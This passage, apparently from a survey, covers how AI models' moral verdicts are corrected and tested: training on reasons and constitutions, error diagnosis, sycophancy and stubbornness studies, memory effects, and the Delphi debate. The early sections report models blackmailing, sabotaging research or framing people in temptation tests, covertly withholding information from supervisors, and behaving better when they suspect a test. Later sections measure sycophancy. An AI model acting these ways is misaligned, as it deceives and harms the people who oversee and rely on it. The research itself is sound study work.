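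People can therefore see which rule the model cites for a particular answer, which they can't do with ordinary fine-tuning. But as with any chain of thought, the citation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research used the method to train models against covert rule-breaking, such as withholding information from a supervisor. In their tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness accounted for part of the drop.

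Both companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, which was revised several times in 2025, combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can change, and often explains a rule through example cases. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, whereas the new one relies more on judgement about the situation. The new constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons, but gives reasons for most of its instructions.

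The change is based on the assumption that a model that has learned the reason for a rule will behave better in cases the rule's writers didn't foresee. This assumption needs to be tested experimentally.

### Whether reasons help a correction carry over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 acted badly in three tests that tempt an AI system to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples.

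| Examples used for fine-tuning | Bad actions in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The assistant resists similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The assistant resists, and more often discusses its ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same kind of example, with more data (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
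| The same advice, without the final rewrite against the constitution | 19% |

The assistant does the right thing in every example in the second and third rows, so the rows differ in how it responds. To get the better responses, the researchers added instructions to the prompt to encourage ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. "Reasoning" here means the explanation written for the user, since the model's extended chain of thought was switched off.

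Training on the advice in the fifth row worked as well with a small fraction of the data, even though in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant section of the constitution. Without the rewrite, most of the benefit disappeared. This process is close to the 2022 critique and revision method, applied to subtler cases.

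These results support training on reasons, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instructions and the rewriting probably also made the answers more careful and more relevant. A cleaner experiment would keep each answer and remove only the sentences that justify it, or replace them with bad justifications for the same action. The comparisons also tested examples of good conduct with and without explanations, rather than a rule with and without its reason.

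The comparison with advice is harder to dismiss, because a model that had only learned to recognise a tempting scenario would gain little from training on conversations about other people's dilemmas. The model trained on those conversations also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct than models trained on close copies of the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught models the contents of the constitution better than the same information written as questions and answers. But the researchers name as a key risk that a model could learn to recite the constitution perfectly and still not act on it.

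### Diagnosing an error before correcting it

In a smaller project, *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to explain what is wrong with a reply before rewriting it. They want models to notice hostility in remarks that contain no offensive words, such as "let's donate a boat for them to go home", said about immigrants.

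They use two procedures. The short one, for openly offensive language, has the model find the offensive words and explain how to remove them. The long one has five steps:

1. Identify the actions that the reply mentions or implies.
2. Work out their consequences.
3. Use the consequences to explain which moral foundations are at stake, such as care, fairness or loyalty.
4. Explain whether the reply agrees or conflicts with those foundations.
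5. If it conflicts, identify which actions to change, and explain why the revised reply is better.

The training data for the long procedure came from 23,600 exchanges in an existing collection. Annotators had already judged the replies, named the moral foundations and written better versions, and a language model, DeepSeek, filled in the reasoning that connected these steps. For the short procedure, Chen and colleagues used 2,000 passages from a collection of toxic and harmless text, and DeepSeek wrote the corrected versions as well as the reasoning. In both cases, DeepSeek wrote the reasons to fit a known answer, as was done for some of the proofs from Logic-Explainer.

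The table gives the average toxicity of the rewritten replies for two small versions of Llama, scored from 0 to 1 by an automatic tool.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to rewrite the reply | 0.315 | 0.187 |
| Fine-tuning without reasons | 0.429 | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuning with ordinary step-by-step reasons | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| Fine-tuning with the short diagnosis | 0.038 | 0.037 |
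| Fine-tuning with the long diagnosis | 0.057 | 0.045 |

Fine-tuning with reasons of any kind worked much better than fine-tuning without them. But fine-tuning without reasons did worse than no fine-tuning at all, which suggests that this baseline wasn't working properly. Ordinary step-by-step reasons are a fairer comparison, and the gain over them was small, especially for the larger model. In a separate check, three people compared 300 pairs of rewritten replies without knowing which method produced each one, and preferred the short diagnosis to the ordinary reasons 64% of the time.

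The diagnoses also helped models that hadn't received the training. Chen and colleagues gave three other models harmful replies to correct, along with the diagnoses. Mistral-7B's accuracy was 23.8% on its own, 76.7% with ordinary reasons and 83.8% with the long diagnosis. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the corresponding figures were 75.7%, 77.1% and 86.0%.

The long procedure was meant to address indirect prejudice, but the evidence on this is less clear. In an earlier version of the paper, the long procedure has the best scores on questions that invite stereotypes. The text of the revised version repeats this claim, but in its table the short procedure has the higher score in all nine comparisons.

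Chen and colleagues tested whether the correction depends on the diagnosis, which few such studies do. They took the actions or words that the model had identified as harmful, replaced them with random ones, and let the model continue. The rewritten replies then resembled the harmful content more closely, with similarity rising from 0.660 to 0.715 for the long procedure and from 0.781 to 0.863 for the short one. So the correction depended partly on the written diagnosis. When they gave the model the correct moral foundations in place of its own, its score for judging replies rose only from 0.656 to 0.676, so naming the foundation may matter less than identifying the action.

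### Choosing a method

These methods differ in how much people have to write and in what remains readable afterwards.

| Method | Who writes the correction | How much the experiments used | What people can inspect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory interactive learning | A person marks parts of examples | A few dozen marked images in the easiest case | The marks, and new explanations from the model | Retrain without the marks |
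| Language feedback | A person comments on individual answers | 100 comments | The comments and the chosen revisions | Return to an earlier copy |
| C3PO | A person writes one comment, and models write the examples | One comment and a few thousand generated prompts | The comment and the examples on each side of its boundary | Remove the comment's add-on weights |
| Written principles | Developers write a document, and models apply it | From a short list to a long constitution | The document, and any principle the model cites | Edit the document and retrain |
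| Diagnosis and correction | Annotators or a model write better replies, and a model adds the reasons | 2,000 or 23,600 examples | The diagnosis that comes with each new correction | Return to an earlier copy |

The housing association critic's correction about the accent is a good candidate for training because she can write pairs of complaints that differ only in that detail and require the same verdict. Her comment about dying parents would suit C3PO once she is sure of it. She is unlikely to write a constitution, but the company that built the model may have written one, and her corrections would have to work on top of it.

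The materials in the fourth column show what the developer tried to teach, but not what the model learned. Asking the model which principle it follows would be a way to check, if its answer matched its conduct. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training to make the two match, in which a model states a rule for how it handles a kind of request and earns a reward when its responses fit the rule. Researchers can adjust the stated rule, the responses or both. Consistency also improved for categories of request and principles that the training had left out. A consistent model may still follow a bad principle, but critics can object to the specific principle it states.

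C3PO makes a correction easiest to remove, because Stephan and colleagues kept the model's original weights fixed and stored each comment's effect in a separate, much smaller set that they add to the originals. The critic could therefore switch off her correction and rerun a complaint, as she could with a saved comment. When Stephan and colleagues added the weights for two comments together, in ten different pairs, the model followed both about as well as it had followed each alone. They didn't test dozens of comments at once, or comments that contradict each other.

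## Testing whether a correction has taken hold

Suppose the housing association's critic tells the model that someone at a dying parent's bedside has a good excuse for breaking a small promise. The model replies, "You are right," and says the man who failed to feed the dog is not to blame. It may have learned her reason, or only that this man is not to blame. Or it may agree with whatever a user says, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. All three would produce the same reply, so she has to test the model on other cases.

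### A test in four parts

The critic runs the first three parts in new conversations, so that the model can't just repeat what it has agreed to.

1. She rewords the same case. The complaint now starts with the mother's illness and gives the dog a name. The model should still excuse the man.
2. She writes new cases under the same principle. A woman fails to let in her neighbour's plumber because her father is dying. The model should excuse her too, although the complaint mentions no dog.
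3. She writes nearby cases where the principle doesn't apply, much like the near misses that C3PO uses in training. A man forgets the dog because he is visiting his mother, who has a cold. The model should still blame him.
4. She gives deliberately bad corrections. The model rightly blames a man who went to a party, and she tells it that he had been looking forward to the party for weeks and so had a good excuse. The model should keep its verdict.

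For a correction trained into the model, each possibility predicts a different pattern:

| What the model learned | Reworded case | New case | Nearby case | Bad correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reason | Excuses | Excuses | Blames | Rejects it |
| The single answer | Excuses | Blames | Blames | Could go either way |
| A rule that is too broad | Excuses | Excuses | Excuses | Could go either way |
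| Only to agree | Blames | Blames | Blames | Accepts it |

A model that receives a saved comment as input could pass the first two parts of the test just by matching its answers to the comment, so the bad corrections matter more for that model. But a model whose answers never change would pass the last two parts, so the test needs all four parts.

She also has to allow for verdicts that vary from run to run, as in the test for the accent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports verdicts from four models on 2,939 personal disputes and nearly 30,000 altered versions. The verdicts flipped mainly in disputes where the model's answers to the original text already varied.

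### Counting good and bad corrections

Suppose the association collects 100 complaints that the model judged wrongly and 100 that it judged rightly. The critic writes a valid correction for each wrong verdict and a bad one for each right verdict. The valid corrections change 80 of the wrong verdicts, but the bad ones also change 70 of the right verdicts, so the first figure alone would make the corrections look more successful than they were.

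The model changes its verdict 70% of the time even when the reason is worthless. Only the remaining 10 percentage points can reflect the merit of the reasons, and even those may arise because the model was less sure of the verdicts it got wrong.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that helps with this. For every case, the researchers plant each of the two possible verdicts in the conversation as if the model had given it, then add either a line of pressure or a neutral line. The association could plant a wrong verdict and correct it, then plant the right verdict on the same complaint and attack it with a bad reason. The neutral line would show how often the model changes its verdict when nobody has criticized it.

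Now compare a second model, which changes 50% of its wrong verdicts after valid corrections and 10% of its right ones after bad corrections. It misses more good advice, but its gap is 40 points. The better choice depends on how many of the corrections it will receive are valid:

| Valid corrections out of 100 | First model: fixed minus spoiled | Second model: fixed minus spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 − 7 = 65 | 45 − 1 = 44 |
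| 50 | 40 − 35 = 5 | 25 − 5 = 20 |
| 30 | 24 − 49 = −25 | 15 − 7 = 8 |

The first model does better only if more than two thirds of the corrections are valid. If fewer than about 47% are valid, the association would do better to ignore the corrections than to use this model.

### Pressure towards the right answer and away from it

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measured both rates. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from the ETHICS collection, each with two possible answers. They then asked every question again, preceded by a note claiming that experts, or a majority of respondents, favoured one of the answers. Some notes supported the answer that the dataset counts as correct and others supported the alternative, in weak, medium and strong versions. With three different instructions to the model, this produced 972,000 responses.

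The table shows the results for the strong notes. "Spoiled" is the share of right answers that became wrong after a misleading note, and "fixed" is the share of wrong answers that became right after a helpful one.

| Model | Factual: spoiled | Factual: fixed | Moral: spoiled | Moral: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4% | 48.3% | 68.2% | 62.4% |
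| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.3% | 20.8% | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1% | 60.6% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.4% | 41.6% | 67.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.9% | 71.1% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-24B | 25.1% | 54.5% | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 36.0% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3% | 21.7% | 43.4% | 44.5% |
| Average | 31.8% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

For each model, Kim and Flanigan divide the rate at which it follows good pressure by the rate at which it follows bad pressure, then average these ratios across models. A ratio of 1 means that a model follows both equally often. The average was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. The moral ratios ranged only from 0.92 to 1.17, while the factual ones varied widely, with three models below 1.

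They also tried two remedies. Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer raised both rates on moral questions, to 50.7% spoiled and 51.0% fixed. Telling the models to judge independently of outside opinion lowered both, to 16.3% and 17.2%. Neither remedy made the models reliably more selective on moral questions, although the instruction to judge independently raised the ratio for factual questions to 1.95.

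To see why reasoning hadn't helped, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 responses in which a model had reasoned briefly and then given in to a misleading note. In 35% of the factual responses, the model reasoned its way to the right conclusion but still gave the wrong answer. This happened in 16% of the responses to moral questions, while in 82% the model had incorporated the note into its reasoning. For example, one model argued that staying up late to help your boss is common and therefore acceptable.

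The moral result has a serious weakness. Before seeing any note, the models matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. Thomas and colleagues, among others, found far higher agreement on the same dataset. If the labels were random, "helpful" and "misleading" notes would differ in name only, and even a perfectly discerning model would follow both equally often. We would therefore expect a ratio near 1 when the models match the labels only by chance.

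Kim and Flanigan suggest instead that models lack a firm moral standard to check the note against. But at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer to about two thirds of the moral questions, and on those questions their answers matched the labels only about 51% of the time. An error in converting the questions to A/B format, or a shared tendency to pick one letter, could explain both results.

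The notes also contain only endorsements, without reasons, and the models never saw their own first answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model would respond to the critic's comment about a dying parent. Its main lesson is that the choice of measure matters, because counting only spoiled answers would have made the instruction to judge independently seem to work well.

Newer models show a similar link between how often they adopt a user's suggestion and how often they adopt the same suggestion from a more credible source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the more credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also revises far less often than Sonnet 5 when the source is more credible.

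More room to reason may weaken the link between sycophancy and self-correction. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the two behave like a single tendency to change the answer when a model can't finish its reasoning. With enough room they separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. But when Kim and Flanigan removed the length limit for GPT-4o, it followed misleading expert notes on moral questions 56% of the time, up from about 10% without written reasoning. They report only the effect of misleading notes for this test, so the influence of helpful notes may have risen as much or more.

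Users can also influence a verdict without arguing for one. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having them judge people's conduct independently and then reply to those people. Models that had judged a person's act wrong often left that judgement out of the reply. A critic who tests a model only with neutral descriptions could therefore miss a fault that appears when a user describes their own broken promise.

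### Remembered opinions

A user's opinion can affect a model's moral answers long after the conversation in which it came up. *Recalling Too Well* tests this on 200 cases from Moral Stories, which excludes controversial norms. It pairs the cases with conversations in which a simulated user defends a norm that would excuse the immoral action. A memory system stores notes on the conversation, and the model then receives the case as a new question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer it had given on its own to the wrong one favoured by the user's view. It also includes science and medical questions on which the user had a misconception, for comparison.

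| What the model received with the question | Moral cases | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat run) | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The notes did much more damage than the conversation they came from, even though Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens. The main cause seems to be that the systems leave out some of the assistant's side. If a user says that reading a partner's messages is fine and the assistant objects, a system that records only the user's side stores the opinion without the objection. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which seems to keep more of the assistant's side, criticism reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user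 accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

When the user's opinion was right, the stored notes or the conversation corrected 72% to 87% of the moral answers that the model had got wrong. The researchers conclude that memory corrects wrong answers as readily as it corrupts right ones, but the correction rates they report are higher. With a supportive assistant, Mem0's notes fixed 87% of wrong answers and spoiled 44% of right ones, while the whole conversation fixed 72% and spoiled 16%. However, the model got only about one moral case in twenty wrong unaided, so the correction rates rest on very few cases.

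The researchers tested three remedies on Mem0:

- A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced the rate of spoiled moral answers from 41.0% to 26.5%. It also slightly reduced accuracy on a separate test of what the system remembers.
- Making Mem0 record the assistant's statements as well reduced the rate to 20.3%. The researchers did this by labelling those statements as the user's, so the notes often mixed up who believed what.
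- Replacing the notes with a short summary of both sides reduced the rate to 12.8% and slightly improved the memory test.

The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they might work less well over months of use. The association could adopt the basic idea by storing any objection beside a critic's comment. It should also repeat the fourth part of the test after a delay, because a model that rejects a bad correction may later follow a stored note of it.

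### The same question in other words

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) appears to show that models often fail the first part of the test. The researchers wrote four moral scenarios and, for each scenario, three versions of a question for each of three moral theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). They gave the 36 prompts to three fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the 108 responses into modal logic, which can express that something is obligatory, permitted or possible. The researchers then compared the three responses in each set pair by pair and looked for contradictions.

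The highest contradiction rate, 78% (seven of nine pairs), came from the deontological questions about a dying woman with dementia whose child lies to her about her husband's death. Several other scenarios had no contradictions. The paper reports average rates of 25% for deontology, 22% for utilitarianism and 14% for virtue ethics, but the individual results in its tables average 25%, 19% and 8%.

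Many of the versions that Nokhiz and colleagues call morally equivalent are not. One version about the dying woman describes lying to her as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and includes the question "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule before the duty to protect her, and includes the same question. The questions concern opposite acts, so someone with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other. The versions also give different arguments, and a reasonable person may change her mind after reading an argument she hadn't considered.

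Some of the contradictions are doubtful too. Llama said in one response that the morality of the lie depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and on the long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues count this pair as inconsistent because the two formulas differ in meaning, but the second could be a more detailed version of the first. The prompts also never name a theory, so a model that draws on several isn't departing from one it was told to use. The study shows that framing changes what these models write about a case, but it doesn't establish how often they contradict themselves within one theory.

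Verdicts changed less in a test that used closer paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five newer model families each gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, but the results suggest that the association should check its rewordings before it blames the model. Two people could read both versions and confirm that they describe the same act, with the same facts and no new argument.

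### Revisions that miss the feedback

A model can also accept a correction and then fail to carry it out. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models try a task up to five times, with feedback after each failure. Most of the tasks were not moral ones, such as programming, following complicated instructions, answering medical questions and applying specialist rules.

Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. It found that 44% addressed everything the feedback asked for, 34% addressed some of it, and 22% addressed none. A second model agreed with its classification for 80% of the revisions they both checked, but no people labelled the revisions.

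Some models didn't revise at all. In the programming tasks, 48% of the new attempts by Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the previous one. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that was missing from the instructions but shown in the feedback. On its fourth attempt, the model wrote that the instructions contained a copying error, but it kept the old name in its code. This is similar to writing "You are right" and then giving the same verdict.

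Other revisions changed the wrong thing. GPT-5.2, acting as an adviser on side jobs, was supposed to decline questions on other subjects. The model answered a user who asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and then received feedback that it should have declined. It still answered the question in all five attempts, changing only which painting job it recommended.

A revision that meets every request can still fail by breaking something that was right before. In one of Yen and colleagues' examples, a review of a podcast's ethics and content safety under 18 requirements, GPT-5.2 fixed some faults and introduced others. The association should therefore rerun complaints that the model judged correctly before the correction, as well as those it got wrong.

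The quality of the feedback also made a large difference. On one set of specialist tasks, models that tried again without feedback met 36.5% of the requirements they had failed at first. With criticism from a model that didn't know the grading criteria, they met 36.8%, and with criticism from one that did, they met 73.8%. Someone criticizing a model's moral verdicts usually has no list of criteria, and unless she has worked out what a good verdict requires, her comments may help no more than asking the model to try again.

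### Models that resist valid corrections

The easiest way to make a model less sycophantic is to make it less likely to change its answers for any reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) examines several methods that discourage models from giving in to unsupported pressure. These methods often also made the models less likely to revise an answer when the user supplied real evidence. Giving in to pressure and responding to evidence seem to depend partly on the same components of the network, which may be why researchers find it hard to reduce the first and keep the second.

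Instructions can also go wrong. *SWAY* (2026), which covers moral judgements, preferences and debates, reports that an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic made Llama agree with users more. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected, disagreeing with users more than they had without it. A model that always disagrees with its critics would be as useless to the housing association as one that always agrees with them.

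Stubbornness may be less common than sycophancy, at least on questions with known answers. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores the two separately on multiple-choice questions and finds little stubbornness in most models. But a test that includes only bad corrections can't detect stubbornness. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a simulated engineering student insists that correct work is wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash upheld the work 46.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 98.5%. A model that approved everything would score 100% on this part, so a high score doesn't show good judgment unless the model is also tested on work that really is wrong.

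### Why yielding needs a standard

An engineering student's answer can be checked by calculation. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), the researchers set a comparable standard by fixing the right response to every question before the test. They count a model as sycophantic if it adopts a user's unsupported answer instead of the right one, and as stubborn if it keeps its own answer when the supplied context supports another. Without this standard, they could tell only whether the model had changed its answer.

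Suppose one critic tells the model that the man's dying mother excuses him from his promise to look after an animal, and another tells it that the promise comes first. In disputes of this kind, the model accepts 80% of the first critic's corrections and 70% of the second's. This 10-point gap favours good corrections if the first critic is right and bad ones if the second is. The model behaves the same way in either case, so the association can't find out which critic is right by testing it more.

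The same problem affects how readily a model should accept corrections. A model that accepts them easily does well if most are valid and badly otherwise, and the association can't estimate how many are valid without deciding which ones are.

The association can partly test this with corrections that nobody seriously disputes. Some rest on a checkable fact, such as whether the man's phone was broken. Others concern cases on which nearly everyone agrees, like those in Moral Stories. The critics should agree on the answers before they read the model's replies. But a model that handles these easy cases well may still accept too many or too few corrections on hard ones. For the dog and the dying mother, the association can record how often the model's answers match each critic's, but it can't call either rate too high until somebody decides which critic is right.

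## Deciding whose corrections count and whether the result is ethics

The housing association's two critics still disagree about whether having a dying mother excuses the man for not feeding his neighbour's dog. A better explanation from the model wouldn't settle this, because the critics already agree about what the man did and why the model blamed him. The association has to choose whose correction the model should follow, and it should explain that choice to the other critic.

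### The dispute over Delphi

The association could ask a large number of people and side with the majority. Delphi, which learned its verdicts from crowdworkers, works in roughly this way. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticised the idea soon after Delphi's release, and they published a revised version as *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Their main argument has four steps:

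1. Delphi learns to predict what its annotators would write about a situation, so the most it can learn is what a poll of those annotators would find.
2. A poll describes opinion. Most people may call an act rude even if there is nothing wrong with it.
3. Delphi doesn't report a poll, however. Its output is "it's rude", which is a judgement about how people ought to behave.
4. Anyone who uses these predictions as verdicts therefore turns the annotators' opinions into a standard for everyone, without any argument that the opinions are right.

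Suppose 60 of 100 annotators would call an act rude and 40 would call it fine. A poll would report both figures. A system that always gives the most likely answer would output "it's rude", and its users would not learn from it that 40% disagreed.

Averaging can work well for questions of fact. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues reply that moral questions, unlike the weight of an ox, have no answer that anyone can check. But their objection to averaging holds even if moral questions do have right answers. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, and a prejudice makes most people wrong in the same direction. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which majorities hold in some parts of Europe. A model trained on those majorities' judgments could learn it.

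Moral opinion also changes because some people argue against what most others accept, as happened in the United States over slavery and homosexuality. Talat and colleagues conclude that people need a right to contest moral verdicts and to know the norms behind them. A crowdworker can be asked to defend her own judgement, but Delphi combines many people's judgements into a new verdict that none of them made, so none of them has to defend it.

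In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defend the project on several of these points. They describe Delphi as a system for predicting judgements, release its data without endorsing the judgements in it, and write that it isn't ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions. They had Delphi learn from examples partly to limit the influence of their own values, since whoever writes a machine's rules must decide which principles to consider. They also accept that crowdworkers share prejudices. Their remedy comes from Rawls's later method of reflective equilibrium, in which general principles and particular judgements correct each other.

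To test this, they built a hybrid system. It splits a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. A program then finds the verdict that fits best with the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally extreme questions designed to make Delphi err, such as one about genocide for the greater good, and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

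This defence has two weaknesses. First, calling an output a prediction doesn't control how people use it. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick more considerate sentences for stories, and other researchers have used it to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions. In both cases, a prediction of American crowdworkers' judgments determines what a machine does. Second, the hybrid's designers regain the discretion they had hoped to avoid, because somebody had to choose Gert's rules over another philosopher's.

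Another of their results shows how easily description and prescription mix. In the test on human rights statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", Delphi's error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have" to "should have". Some of the original errors may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people. Someone who sees only the answer "no" can't tell whether it means that poor people lack the right or ought to lack it.

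Talat and colleagues would rather give machines safety features than moral judgement, since a seat belt can prevent injuries without moral reasoning. That is sensible for a car, but a model that judges complaints between neighbours has to make moral judgements, so on their view the association probably shouldn't use one.

### Users, experts and the public

If the association does use a model, it could take corrections from individual users, from experts, or from principles that the public has chosen. Each source handles the disagreement about the dog differently.

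| Who corrects the model | What happens to the disagreement | Where this works best | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of annotators | The larger side wins, and the output hides the smaller one | Questions on which nearly everyone agrees | A shared prejudice becomes the standard |
| Each user | Each critic gets a model that agrees with her | Choices that mainly affect the user | The association still has to give both neighbours one answer |
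| A panel of experts | The panel argues the case and then votes or reaches agreement | Cases that need training or close attention | Whoever picks the panel may decide the outcome |
| The public, through principles | Only principles with broad support survive | General standards for a widely used model | The surviving principles may not decide the case |

Letting people correct their own assistants avoids the conflict only when nobody else has a stake in the result. A woman can teach her assistant how frank to be in letters to her sister, but she can't reasonably teach it to give her neighbours' complaints less weight than her own.

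Experts can defend their judgements and may notice considerations others have missed. But training in ethics doesn't make people agree, and moral philosophers still dispute when a promise is binding.

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public how an AI system should behave. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants used a website called Polis to vote on short statements about the system's behaviour and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

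Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote, and here it found two. To find statements with support in both, it multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

Consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 95% of A and 20% of B support a statement, 80% of all participants support it, but its consensus score is 0.19. A statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although fewer people support it. The formula partly protects a minority against a large majority, provided that the minority's members vote alike often enough for the software to identify them as a group.

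The researchers merged similar statements into a list of principles, used Anthropic's method for written principles to train a model on it, and compared the result with a model trained on Anthropic's own list. The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test.

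This shows that a company can train a working model on principles that the public chose. However, the method mostly deals with disagreement by leaving out the disputed statements. Participants proposed that an AI system should put the common good before individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the groups, so the model received no instruction from the public on this question. Participants would probably approve a principle that people should keep their promises, but probably not a ranking of dogs and dying mothers. The researchers also made choices that affected the result, such as how much consensus to require and which statements to merge.

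When the principles don't cover a case, the model falls back on its existing habits. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgements with people's on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models matched people's judgements when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of views and relied on a narrower set of values. A prompt that encourages a model to consider more values reduced this gap considerably.

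In the dog's case, the association could have the model present both critics' reasons and let a named official decide. The neighbours could appeal that decision. The losing critic would still think it wrong, but she would know who made it and how to challenge it.

### Olson's argument from luck

The public, the experts and the official may all be wrong, and a model that learns only from them would have no basis for rejecting their errors. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) illustrates the danger with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Some users taught it abusive language, and Microsoft withdrew it on the day of its release.

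Olson argues that a well-behaved chatbot built the same way would only have been luckier. A system that takes all its moral beliefs from other people would have believed the opposite if they had taught it the opposite, so any true moral belief it holds is true because its data happened to be good. Philosophers call this epistemic luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment is lucky in the same way, because she has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is.

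Olson exempts conventions, such as wearing a suit to a business meeting. People learn these by hearing what others expect, and there is no deeper fact for them to miss. But he thinks an agent should be able to see that injuring people is wrong even when everyone around it denies this.

He therefore proposes that a system learn norms from people but also have a few basic moral principles that training can't override. For each norm it learns, the system tries to find a justification that ends in one of these principles. The norm against hitting people with a bat can be justified this way, because hitting someone with a bat injures them and injuring people is wrong. The norm about suits has no such justification, so the system treats it as a local custom. If a Twitter user writes that people should hate some ethnic group, the system can record that the user holds this view without adopting it.

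Olson also describes a test, based on questionnaires that psychologists use to find out whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions:

1. Developers train the system on ordinary verdicts and ask it which acts are permissible and why.
2. They train it again on the same cases with the verdicts reversed, along with invented exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop".
3. They repeat the questions. Verdicts about conventions should now be reversed, and verdicts about moral wrongs should stay the same.

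Olson didn't run the test, but it would show whether a model merely follows its latest teacher. It would also measure how well the model is protected against dishonest critics, and every method of correcting a machine in words needs that protection.

Moral disagreement makes both the proposal and the test harder to apply. Each of the association's critics can trace her view to a principle most people accept, one to the care people owe a dying parent and the other to the wrong of letting a helpless animal suffer. The system could justify both norms but would still need to rank them, and the critics disagree about the ranking.

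The test also requires someone to sort moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Olson's example of a mere breach of convention is a boy who enters a girls' bathroom, but many people would say this raises moral questions about privacy. If the system kept its verdict after the second round of training, some would count that as moral knowledge and others as a failure to learn a custom.

Valid exceptions can also be hard to tell from absurd ones. The one about coffee shops is absurd, but "you can cut people open in an operating theatre" has the same form and is true of surgeons. A system that rejects every exception to its principles would also reject valid corrections. To tell valid exceptions from absurd ones, it has to work out which exceptions the reasons behind a principle allow, and it can't do that from the principle alone.

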